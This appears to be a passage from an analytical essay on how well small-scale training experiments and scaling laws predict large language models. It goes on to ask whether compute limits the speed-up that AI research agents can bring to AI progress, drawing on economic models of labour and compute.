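Researchers can make hundreds of attempts at these sizes. If data grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million.

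But a model with 268 million parameters is still small. Training one at 20 tokens per parameter takes about 9 × 10^18 operations, roughly a millionth of a frontier run of 10^25. The step from 34 to 268 million parameters is also only eightfold. The experiment is good evidence that scaling laws exist in very small models, but it cannot show that the same curves continue to frontier scale.

The team also compares designs by loss alone, assuming that models trained on the same text to the same loss have the same abilities. This held for the few benchmarks they checked, but it does not hold for every architecture. Some of Tay and colleagues' designs reached the same loss but scored very differently on SuperGLUE.

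### Pre-Norm and Post-Norm at 134 million parameters

Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on a question that had taken researchers nearly three years to settle. The original Transformer used Post-Norm, which made training delicate. Researchers proposed Pre-Norm in 2018, but others, in an influential 2019 study, still preferred Post-Norm for translation between languages with plenty of data. A theoretical analysis in 2020 largely settled the debate in favour of Pre-Norm. Its advantage is greatest in deep models, which take more compute to test.

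The team trained 128 Pre-Norm configurations at each of three sizes (4, 34 and 134 million parameters) and 511, 512 and 128 Post-Norm configurations at those sizes, respectively. By the conversion above, all these runs combined took less compute than five runs at a billion parameters. Pre-Norm scaled better across the tested sizes, even though the team tried about four times as many Post-Norm configurations at the two smaller ones. Pre-Norm also became much easier to tune as it grew, while Post-Norm became only slightly easier, and many of its configurations still ended at a clearly worse loss.

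Beyond 134 million parameters, the forecast depends on whether the two designs are assumed to share the same irreducible loss. If they do, Pre-Norm stays ahead, but if each has its own, the fitted curves eventually cross and Post-Norm wins. Lourie and colleagues favoured Pre-Norm because it performed better where they had data, and because a design that is hard to tune, like Post-Norm, may never reach its theoretical best.

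The reasoning is sensible, but the team already knew the right answer. A harder test would be to apply the method to two designs whose ranking at large scale is still unknown.

### How errors grow with distance

The two forecasts for Post-Norm differ because the small models' losses are still far above the irreducible loss E, so very different values of E fit them almost equally well. When Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but gave widely varying values of E. At a large enough scale, E accounts for most of the predicted loss. Choosing the design with the lowest extrapolated loss then amounts to comparing two poorly known values of E, so the team trusts the curves mainly near the tested sizes.

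Errors in the exponent also grow with the range of extrapolation, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains. If the exponent is wrong by δ, extrapolating to r times as much compute changes the predicted reducible loss by a factor of r^δ. An error of 0.005 changes the prediction by about 1% over a tenfold extrapolation and by about 7% over a millionfold one.

The mix of small runs matters as well. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, then D = 20N and the usual law becomes

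L = E + A/N^a + B/(20N)^b.

Both terms now depend only on N. If a and b are equal, the runs determine only the sum A + B/20^b, so many pairs of A and B fit equally well. The fitted curve may predict the loss of larger models at the same ratio but fail for a model trained on 200 tokens per parameter. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), laws of this form fitted to a single ratio explained on average 78% of the variation in loss at other ratios, while an older formula explained only 50%. Model shape also affects the fit. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues varied width, depth and learning rate in models with up to 2 billion parameters, and found that these choices changed the recommendations drawn from the fitted laws.

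Predictions of a large model's loss from smaller models can be far off. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to data from 485 models. The lowest error they could achieve was typically about 4%. When they borrowed part of the formula from other model families, they predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to within 1% from 1-billion-parameter checkpoints. For the 175-billion-parameter OPT model, the error was 37% when they extrapolated from 8.7 billion parameters and still 15% from 30 billion.

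Choshen and colleagues also cite differences of up to 3.5% between runs that vary only in their random seed. Careful teams see far less variation within a single codebase, where Qiu and colleagues put the noise floor at 0.1%. The higher figure is a reason for caution about isolated runs from different sources, but it doesn't rule out detecting a 1% gain in a controlled comparison. Choshen and colleagues found that, because results vary by seed, several small models sometimes give a better forecast than one larger model.

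### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla

The best-known error of this kind concerned how to divide training compute between parameters and text. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the tables that convert tokens to vectors. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, where C is the training compute. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

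The rule influenced the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Google DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. Three analyses of the results estimated that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, so parameters and training text should grow at about the same rate. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher but only 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on the MMLU knowledge test, more than 7 points above Gopher.

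If compute grows 10,000-fold from a budget where the two rules agree, the older rule recommends a model more than eight times too large.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule explained why their results differed from those of Kaplan's team. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run and measured losses partway through, before the learning rate had fallen. This made short training runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out that many of that team's models had fewer than 100 million parameters.

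Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced the older result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then corrected the method step by step. The table shows the exponent after each step and the best model size it implies for Chinchilla's compute budget.

| Step | Exponent for model size | Implied best size |
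|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the 2020 method | 0.835 | about 3 trillion |
| Count the final layer's compute | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Fit the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Tune the optimizer at each size, without decay | 0.497 | 77 billion |

(The first figure is above 0.73 because Kaplan's team had adjusted their exponent for batch size. Before that adjustment it was 0.88.)

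Fitting the decay to each run made little difference, and the exponent reached 0.5 without any decay at all, so Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation was mostly wrong. The other three corrections mattered more, and all of them addressed errors that were worst in the smallest models:

- Leaving out the final layer understated compute by about 10% in the larger models but by about 90% in the smallest.
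- Warmup, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises to its peak, lasted 1.57 billion tokens in every run. For some small models, this was longer than the best total training length.
- With half a million tokens per batch, small models received only a few hundred updates.

Better settings greatly lowered the loss of the small models but barely changed that of the larger ones, which fits Lourie and colleagues' finding that small models are harder to tune. An error that shrinks as models grow gives the fitted line the wrong slope, so predictions get worse the further the line is extrapolated.

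Pearce and Song reproduced the discrepancy another way in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), without training any models. They used Chinchilla's formula to simulate losses for models of the sizes Kaplan's team had used. When they left the embedding tables out of the parameter count, the exponent came out close to Kaplan's 0.73. They put more weight on how researchers count parameters than Porian and colleagues do, who also blame warmup and tuning. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), other teams have confirmed that parameters and training text should grow at roughly equal rates, though one found that higher-quality text calls for fewer tokens per parameter.

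Once Porian and colleagues had corrected the method, small models were adequate for predicting the best model size for a much larger compute budget. Their fits used budgets of at most 2.6 × 10^19 operations. Chinchilla's budget was about 23,000 times larger, yet the corrected fit implied a model of 77 billion parameters for it, close to the 70 billion that Hoffmann and colleagues had chosen.

### Choosing training text with small models

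Lourie and colleagues limit their advice to changes in the model, because a change in the training text can break the link between loss and ability. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how well small models predict which training text is best for a larger one. They trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by the average of ten benchmarks.

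Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better for a larger model about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The small models used roughly 2% of the larger model's compute. With 25 datasets, there were 300 pairs to compare, so about 60 predictions were wrong.

Some of these mistakes came from noise and others from scaling curves that cross, and the team found the two hard to tell apart. Even at a billion parameters, scores from repeated runs on some datasets had a standard deviation of up to 2 points. None of the eight scaling-law methods the team tried led to better choices than ranking at one size with the same compute, although a scaling law fitted to several sizes can in principle predict a crossing that a single size would miss. Noise in the fitted constants may have cancelled out the benefit of fitting a trend.

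Measuring probabilities instead of accuracy helped on several benchmarks, because probabilities are more sensitive to small improvements. Suppose a small model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20%, but still gives a wrong answer 40%. Its accuracy on that question remains zero, although it has learned something. Using probabilities, the team could choose correctly more than 80% of the time on benchmarks including MMLU, HellaSwag and two coding tests, with only 0.01% of the target compute. On two mathematics benchmarks, the predictions remained little better than guesses.

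In practice, developers tune a large model's training settings for the dataset they have chosen. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025, for ICLR 2026) therefore argues that the best dataset is the one that gives the lowest loss after tuning. DataDecide used the same settings for every dataset at a given model size, so its 80% figure does not measure how well small models predict which dataset is best after tuning.

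Wang and colleagues showed that comparing datasets at fixed training settings can easily mislead. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a widely used collection of web text, and on a version with more of the repeated text removed. At one learning rate, DCLM gave a lower loss and higher benchmark scores, but at a slightly higher rate the other version did better on both measures.

A single training step shows why this can happen. With learning rate η, the change in validation loss is approximately

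Δ = −ηa + ½η²b.

Here a measures how well the training gradient lines up with the gradient on the validation text, and b measures the curvature of the validation loss along the step. Suppose a = 1 and b = 1 for one dataset, and a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 for another. The first dataset lowers the loss more when η is below 0.4, and the second lowers it more when η is above 0.4.

The proposed remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate so low that the first term dominates, between 10^(−6) and 10^(−5) instead of a typical 3 × 10^(−4). Wang and colleagues tried this on 23 datasets with models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, tuning the larger models separately for each dataset. The rank correlation between small and large models rose from below 0.75 at normal learning rates to above 0.92 at the very low rates. A dataset chosen with a normal learning rate could leave the larger model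 with a loss more than 0.25 above the best available.

This is strong evidence up to a billion parameters, since it rests on more than 20,000 training runs. The supporting proof covers only a simplified type of network. The method also inherently depends on the validation text, because at a very low learning rate the ranking mostly reflects how closely each dataset resembles that text. It will favour the wrong data if the validation text represents the intended use poorly. Wang and colleagues did not test training that repeats the same text several times.

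### Benchmarks without a smooth trend

Many benchmark scores do not improve smoothly even when the loss does. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from the study by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 of them, the score had a close straight-line relationship with a simple function of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a clear trend.

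The same task can also behave differently in two experiments. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' models but followed a clean curve in DataDecide's. The two teams used different architectures and question formats, including different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ scores showed no trend in the DataDecide models, probably because those models' losses covered too narrow a range.

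The choice of validation text can even reverse a comparison between training datasets. Among models with the same loss on C4 text, those trained on the RedPajama dataset looked better than those trained on C4 on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The C4 models looked better when the loss was measured on computer code instead.

The 39% figure comes from one collection of models and one family of simple curves, so it does not tell us what share of all tasks is predictable. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports better results from a fit that left out scores less than 5 points above chance. The fit used runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted accuracy at budgets up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error below 3 points. That is accurate enough to plan a model's general level of ability, but not to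 distinguish between most of the changes in the Tencent audit, whose gains at 3 billion parameters were all below 2 points.

Forecasts from small models become less reliable as the gap in training compute between them and the target model grows. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used smaller models to predict how often a large model would solve benchmark problems. The forecasts were useful only when the largest of the smaller models was trained with at least about 1% of the target's compute.

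### Long forecasts that succeeded

Forecasts of loss for a single, carefully scaled recipe have done much better. Marin, an open project that trains language models, published a forecast of the loss for the largest model in its Delphi series before the result was known. The 25-billion-parameter model was trained on 600 billion tokens, using about 10^23 operations. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and was within 0.2% of the final loss. If loss falls as C^(−0.05), where C is compute, a 0.2% error in loss corresponds to an error of about 4% in compute.

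The Delphi recipe removes some common sources of error. Its optimizer combines Adam with Hyperball, so there is no weight decay setting to carry over to larger runs. The learning rate follows a rule related to muP and is also scaled by T^(−0.3), where T is the number of training tokens. Going from the reference length of 2.5 billion tokens to 600 billion cuts the rate to about a fifth.

Marin forecast benchmark scores in two steps. Models trained with less than about 10^21 operations score near chance on many tests, but the probabilities they give to correct answers already improve smoothly as compute increases. The team extrapolated these probabilities, then converted them into scores with a curve fitted to other models.

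Careful tuning also supported a forecast for much larger training budgets in particle physics. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to models trained with at most 3 × 10^18 operations, using the best run from several learning rates and random seeds for each combination of model size and budget. The law predicted the losses of five later models to within 1%, at up to 113 times the largest budget in the fit. Fitted curves have also predicted results in reinforcement learning, as Khatri and colleagues showed with their 100,000-GPU-hour run.

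How accurate a prediction must be depends on the decision it informs. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and describes its predictions for models with 60 to 600 million as a clean transfer. The typical error was about 8%. That may be accurate enough to estimate how much extra data will help, but not to tell which of two optimizers is better when their losses differ by 1%. If loss scales with compute at an exponent of 0.05, an 8% error in loss corresponds to more than a fourfold difference in compute.

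Delphi's 0.2% error would be small enough for that choice if the second optimizer's loss were equally predictable, but Marin's published forecast covers only one recipe. A direct test would be to forecast the losses of two competing recipes from small runs and then train both at 10^23 operations.

A loss forecast also assumes that training stays stable. For an earlier model with 32 billion parameters, Marin reused most of a recipe that had worked at 8 billion. Marin reports in its retrospective that the recipe mostly carried over, but the loss became unstable between about steps 70,000 and 80,000, and the team had to change the recipe during the run.

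## What this means for agents that can iterate quickly only at small scale

AI agents can run many small experiments at once, but laboratories can seldom afford to train models of the size they release. Agents may therefore speed up AI progress by much less than the number of experiments suggests. The argument has five steps:

1. Agents multiply the number of cheap experiments.
2. Some improvements found in small models fail in large ones.
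3. Only large runs can show which improvements hold.
4. Compute and time limit the number of large runs.
5. Total progress therefore speeds up less than the number of experiments does.

Many documented cases, including the learning-rate schedules that agents tuned in ten-minute runs, show that small-scale improvements can fail at larger scales, but not what share of them fail at frontier scale. The other steps need closer examination, because the size of the slowdown depends on how large a check must be and how well agents can choose what to check.

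### More experiments, and more compute to run them on

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August 2026. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The number of experiments per active experimenter was also the highest since tracking began in January 2025.

The agents may not have caused all of that rise, because OpenAI's compute had also grown significantly. The company also does not say how large the experiments were. It names compute as one of the limits on progress and expects compute to matter more as other obstacles shrink.

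Agents are also becoming more reliable, but unevenly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises OpenAI's next report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

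*Data Insights*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. If that continues, laboratories will have more and more agent work for each unit of compute they can use for experiments.

### Illustration: five large tests a week

Suppose that 100 ideas a week pass small tests, that 20% of them would also help a large model, and that a laboratory can run five large tests a week. If it picks five ideas at random, it confirms one gain a week on average. If agents raise the number of ideas that pass small tests to 1,000 and 20% would still help a large model, the laboratory can still test only five and still confirms one on average.

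Extra ideas become useful if the laboratory has a strict enough small test. Suppose a stricter test passes 10% of the ideas that would help and 1% of those that would not. Out of 100 ideas, about 2 good ones and 0.8 bad ones pass. The laboratory fills its remaining places from the other ideas and confirms about 2.4 gains a week. Out of 1,000 ideas, 20 good ones and 8 bad ones pass, so it can fill all five places from this group and confirm about 3.6 gains a week. With only five places, it can never confirm more than five gains a week this way.

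The example also assumes that each large run tests one idea. Karpathy instead combined 20 changes that an agent had found and tested them together. A bundle of 20 ideas contains four that help, and if the other 16 do nothing, the laboratory gets the benefit of all four from one run. But if each idea has a 10% chance of making training diverge, only 12% of bundles will train without diverging (0.9^20), and a failed run does not show which idea caused the divergence.

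Small tests can also lead an agent to reject good ideas before trying them at large scale. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its value was not obvious. It later became important in large models such as PaLM and Falcon. An agent that kept only what helped a small model would probably have dropped it.

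### How large a check has to be

Some of the most important ideas in the field needed little compute by today's standards. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates the compute used to develop methods that open frontier models use. The Transformer took an estimated 4 × 10^19 operations, 250,000 times less than a frontier run of 10^25. FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention, took about 6 × 10^20, and ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory across many chips, took a negligible amount.

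These figures are weaker evidence than they seem against the claim that only large runs can establish an improvement. The original Transformer was large for 2017, so its inventors were testing near the frontier. Their experiments also could not show that the design would still work at 10^25 operations. Other laboratories learned that it did by building larger models over the following years.

Sanderson and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that researchers could keep making progress even if hardware controls cut off their supply of chips, because some advances also help small models. They class three such advances, FlashAttention, layer normalization and rotary position embeddings (a way of encoding word order), as compute-independent, and the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models as compute-dependent.

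Agents that can run only small experiments could make the same kind of progress. But researchers classified these methods after years of use at many sizes. When an agent finds a new method that helps a small model, it can't tell from that result alone which class the method belongs to.

### How many large tests a laboratory can afford

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The other $4.5 billion went to work such as scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and what Epoch calls "derisking runs", which prepare for a final run.

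These figures give a rough upper limit on the number of large tests. If OpenAI had spent the whole $4.5 billion on tests that each cost 1% of the $500 million, it could have run 900 of them, or about 17 a week. At 10% each, it could have run 90, or fewer than two a week. At five tests a week, it could have spent about $17 million on each. The real number was lower because much of the money went to other things.

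According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, a figure that Gundlach and colleagues cite. If tests have to grow as fast as the models, the larger budgets buy few additional tests beyond those that cheaper computation allows.

A lack of compute, rather than a lack of ideas, seems to have held back some experiments at OpenAI. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so researchers evidently had other work ready to run. However, this evidence covers only one week and one kind of training, and the replacement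 experiments may have been less valuable.

### Illustration: a project that has to wait

Time can limit progress even if compute is plentiful. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster:

S = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s),

where f is the share of the original time taken by the part that stays the same, and s is the speedup of everything else.

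A hypothetical ten-week project spends four weeks on large runs and six on reading, coding and small experiments. If agents do the other six weeks of work ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 weeks, a speedup of about 2.2 times. Even if that work took no time, the large runs would still take four weeks.

| Share of time in large runs | Other work 10× faster | Other work 100× faster | Other work instant |
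|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The law limits how soon one project can finish, but it doesn't limit how many projects a laboratory can run at once. While one large run is under way, researchers can prepare another if there is compute for both. A team might also change the share f by using more chips to shorten its runs, stopping bad runs earlier, or skipping some runs.

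Real research does not seem to have such rigid proportions, at least between coding and other work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, examined Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code was useful only alongside a fixed amount of other work. If the other work didn't speed up, code output could at most have doubled, since 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

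An eightfold rise therefore rules out a strict bottleneck of this kind if the new code is as useful as the old. Kwa doubts that it is quite as useful, because AI systems may write longer code for the same job and people now produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand. The comparison also doesn't show whether more research labour can replace large training runs.

### Whether labour can replace compute

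Economists usually study this question with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is compute for research, and L is research labour, human and artificial. All three equal 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters at present. If ρ is below zero, compute and labour are complements, so a shortage of one limits how much more of the other can speed up progress. In that case, with compute fixed at 1, even unlimited labour cannot raise the pace above α^(1/ρ).

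The table gives the pace of progress for several values of ρ, with α = 0.5. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input replaces the other.

| ρ | Elasticity σ | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
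| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With ten times as much labour, all five rows give a speedup of between 1.8 and 3.2. They differ much more at 1,000 times, so it is hard to infer a ceiling from what laboratories have seen so far. The ceilings also depend heavily on α, the weight on compute. At ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 56 if α is 0.2, 5.7 if α is 0.5 (compute and labour matter equally today), and 1.7 if α is 0.8.

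Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of AI companies. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labour and compute are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee.

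They did, and the resulting elasticity was 2.58, which means that labour can largely replace compute. But this treats every operation as equally useful, whatever the size of the experiment. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments:

E = x · (research compute / training compute).

The factor x measures how far researchers can extrapolate. If experiments with a thousandth of the frontier model's compute are good enough, x is 1,000. In this version, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, additional labour achieves nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

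The results differ because frontier models grew faster than compute got cheaper. The price of one operation fell, but the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If operations are what matter for research, companies seem to have switched to a cheaper input, but if near-frontier experiments are what matter, they seem to have depended on an input that was getting more expensive.

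Neither estimate is reliable, and the second depends on a weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so part of the very close fit is automatic. Epoch AI's spending estimate for OpenAI in the same year implies a very different ratio, though the two sources may define training differently.

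### The case against a compute bottleneck

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute probably won't stop AI systems from accelerating AI research until late in the process. Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, but Davidson considers them a poor guide because they typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

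Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments, not compute as such. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are near-frontier ones, which need more compute as the frontier advances. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments at ever smaller fractions of frontier scale. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run also fell over the previous ten years, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

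This historical argument is weaker than it looks. Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the measured progress to a few scale-dependent methods used with ever more compute. If so, measured progress could have continued while the rate of new discoveries fell. The number of researchers also grew over the decade, which may have partly made up for fewer near-frontier experiments. If it did, the history is still evidence against a strict bottleneck, but not against a milder one.

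Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited, extremely capable AI researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Davidson bases this mostly on judgement, including conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Davidson therefore rejects the strong form of the bottleneck argument but still leaves room for compute to make a difference.

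The factor x matters more in this debate than either side's estimate of ρ. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed x does not change their conclusions, because it only multiplies the number of experiments by a constant. But if agents keep getting better at extrapolating, x rises and the same compute yields more useful experiments every year. So far, small runs have been better at predicting the loss of a single recipe than at ranking two similar recipes.

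Some other economic models leave the question open or settle it by assumption. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, which rules out an explosion from software alone. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out bottlenecks in experimental compute but accounts for parallel researchers duplicating one another's work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) allows for such a bottleneck if AI capabilities and experimental compute are strong complements.

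### From faster researchers to faster progress

A common rule of thumb lies between the extremes. It comes from Ryan Greenblatt and makes the pace of progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

This is the case ρ = 0, with slightly more weight on labour than on compute. More labour always speeds up progress, with no ceiling, but each further increase brings less. If compute stays fixed, 100 times as much labour makes progress about 12.6 times faster. Labour is measured as serial labour acceleration, the term used in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A value of 4 means AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

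Kwa used the rule to convert Anthropic's eightfold rise in code into an estimate of overall progress. If half of a researcher's time went to coding and the other half did not speed up, output per researcher rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. With compute fixed, research and development then runs 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling the pace of the company's progress. Doubling it would require researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive.

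*My picture of the present in AI* gives an even lower estimate, that engineers working 1.6 times as fast make overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gain shrinks because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of progress.

These calculations only illustrate the gap between activity and progress, because the exponents are judgements. Direct evidence is scarce because laboratories keep it secret. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

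In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) reports that METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration over the past year to AI. Tadepalli argues that this figure leaves out the growth in research compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute to test their additional ideas. Accounting for that compute lowers AI's share to less than half, which suggests that limits on research compute would slow progress more than METR's figure implies. But if Anthropic bought the compute because its researchers were more productive, part of the compute's effect is still indirectly due to AI.

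In Anthropic's own account, Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, but that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Regular figures on how laboratories divide their compute would help settle how algorithms and compute interact. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing these figures, along with the share of research that AI performs.

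### Choosing better ideas to test

The most direct way around the limit is to make small experiments predict large ones better. In the illustration with five large tests, this raised the number of confirmed gains from 1 to 3.6 a week without more large runs. Agents are well suited to the small-scale parts of this work, such as tuning the baseline as thoroughly as the new method, repeating runs with different seeds, and checking a result in a second codebase. These checks would remove many false leads, but not gains that are real in small models and fail to hold in larger ones.

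Testing ideas at increasing scales can catch some of the small-scale gains that would disappear at full scale. Suppose a full-scale test uses 100 units of compute and a laboratory has 500 units a week, enough for five such tests. It could instead run 100 tests at 1 unit each, 20 at 10 units and 2 at 100 units. If half of the 20 ideas that pass the first stage are good, as are 90% of the 2 that reach the last, the laboratory would confirm an average of 1.8 gains a week, compared with 1 from the five full-scale tests.

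OPTScientist's agents followed a similar plan in their search for optimizers. Because each stage permanently discards ideas, such a plan would drop reinforcement-learning recipes that start slowly but finish ahead. It also cannot detect a crossover beyond the largest scale tested. A laboratory could reduce the first risk by advancing some ideas that do poorly at small scale but improve quickly as size increases.

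A learned predictor could replace some experiments. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) used one to train AI research agents by reinforcement learning. Normally, each solution an agent writes has to run on real hardware to get a score, and these runs account for most of the training cost. The team used a language model to predict the scores instead, and ran only about 10% of the groups of solutions.

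They used the real scores to correct the predictions and gave real results more weight when the predictions were noisy. Training became 3 to 4 times faster. The resulting agents, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, beat open models with 48 and 120 billion on held-out benchmarks.

This approach further reduces the resources that small experiments need, but it is harder to apply to large ones. The predictor worked because the team could keep checking it against real runs, and there are too few frontier-scale results for that. Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the agent's final score. In that bound, the predictor's systematic bias leaves an error that further training does not remove. A predictor trained only on results from small models could have this kind of bias, because its training data would contain no examples of methods whose results reverse at larger sizes.

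### Large clusters and work that needs no large run

Laboratories could also give agents large clusters so that they can work directly on large models, as some of Anthropic's alignment agents did. But this would not increase the number of chips available. At OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale up a system, and agents would have the same budget if they made that decision instead.

Agents could reduce the compute wasted on failed large tests. Suppose that one in five large tests currently produces no result because of a bug or an unnoticed instability. If agents prevented all such failures, the same compute would yield 25% more results. The 79% success rate in monitoring training runs suggests that this is a realistic use, though a missed failure in a large run wastes far more compute than one in a small experiment.

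Other work, such as writing faster kernels, avoids the problem because it needs no large training run. Whitfill and Wu note that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. Such savings also free compute for further experiments.

The gains from faster code are limited, however. If a training run uses 40% of the chips' peak capacity, even perfect software could run the same calculations at most 2.5 times as fast. Further gains have to come from changing what the model computes or how it learns, and the laboratory must again find out whether the change still helps at full size.
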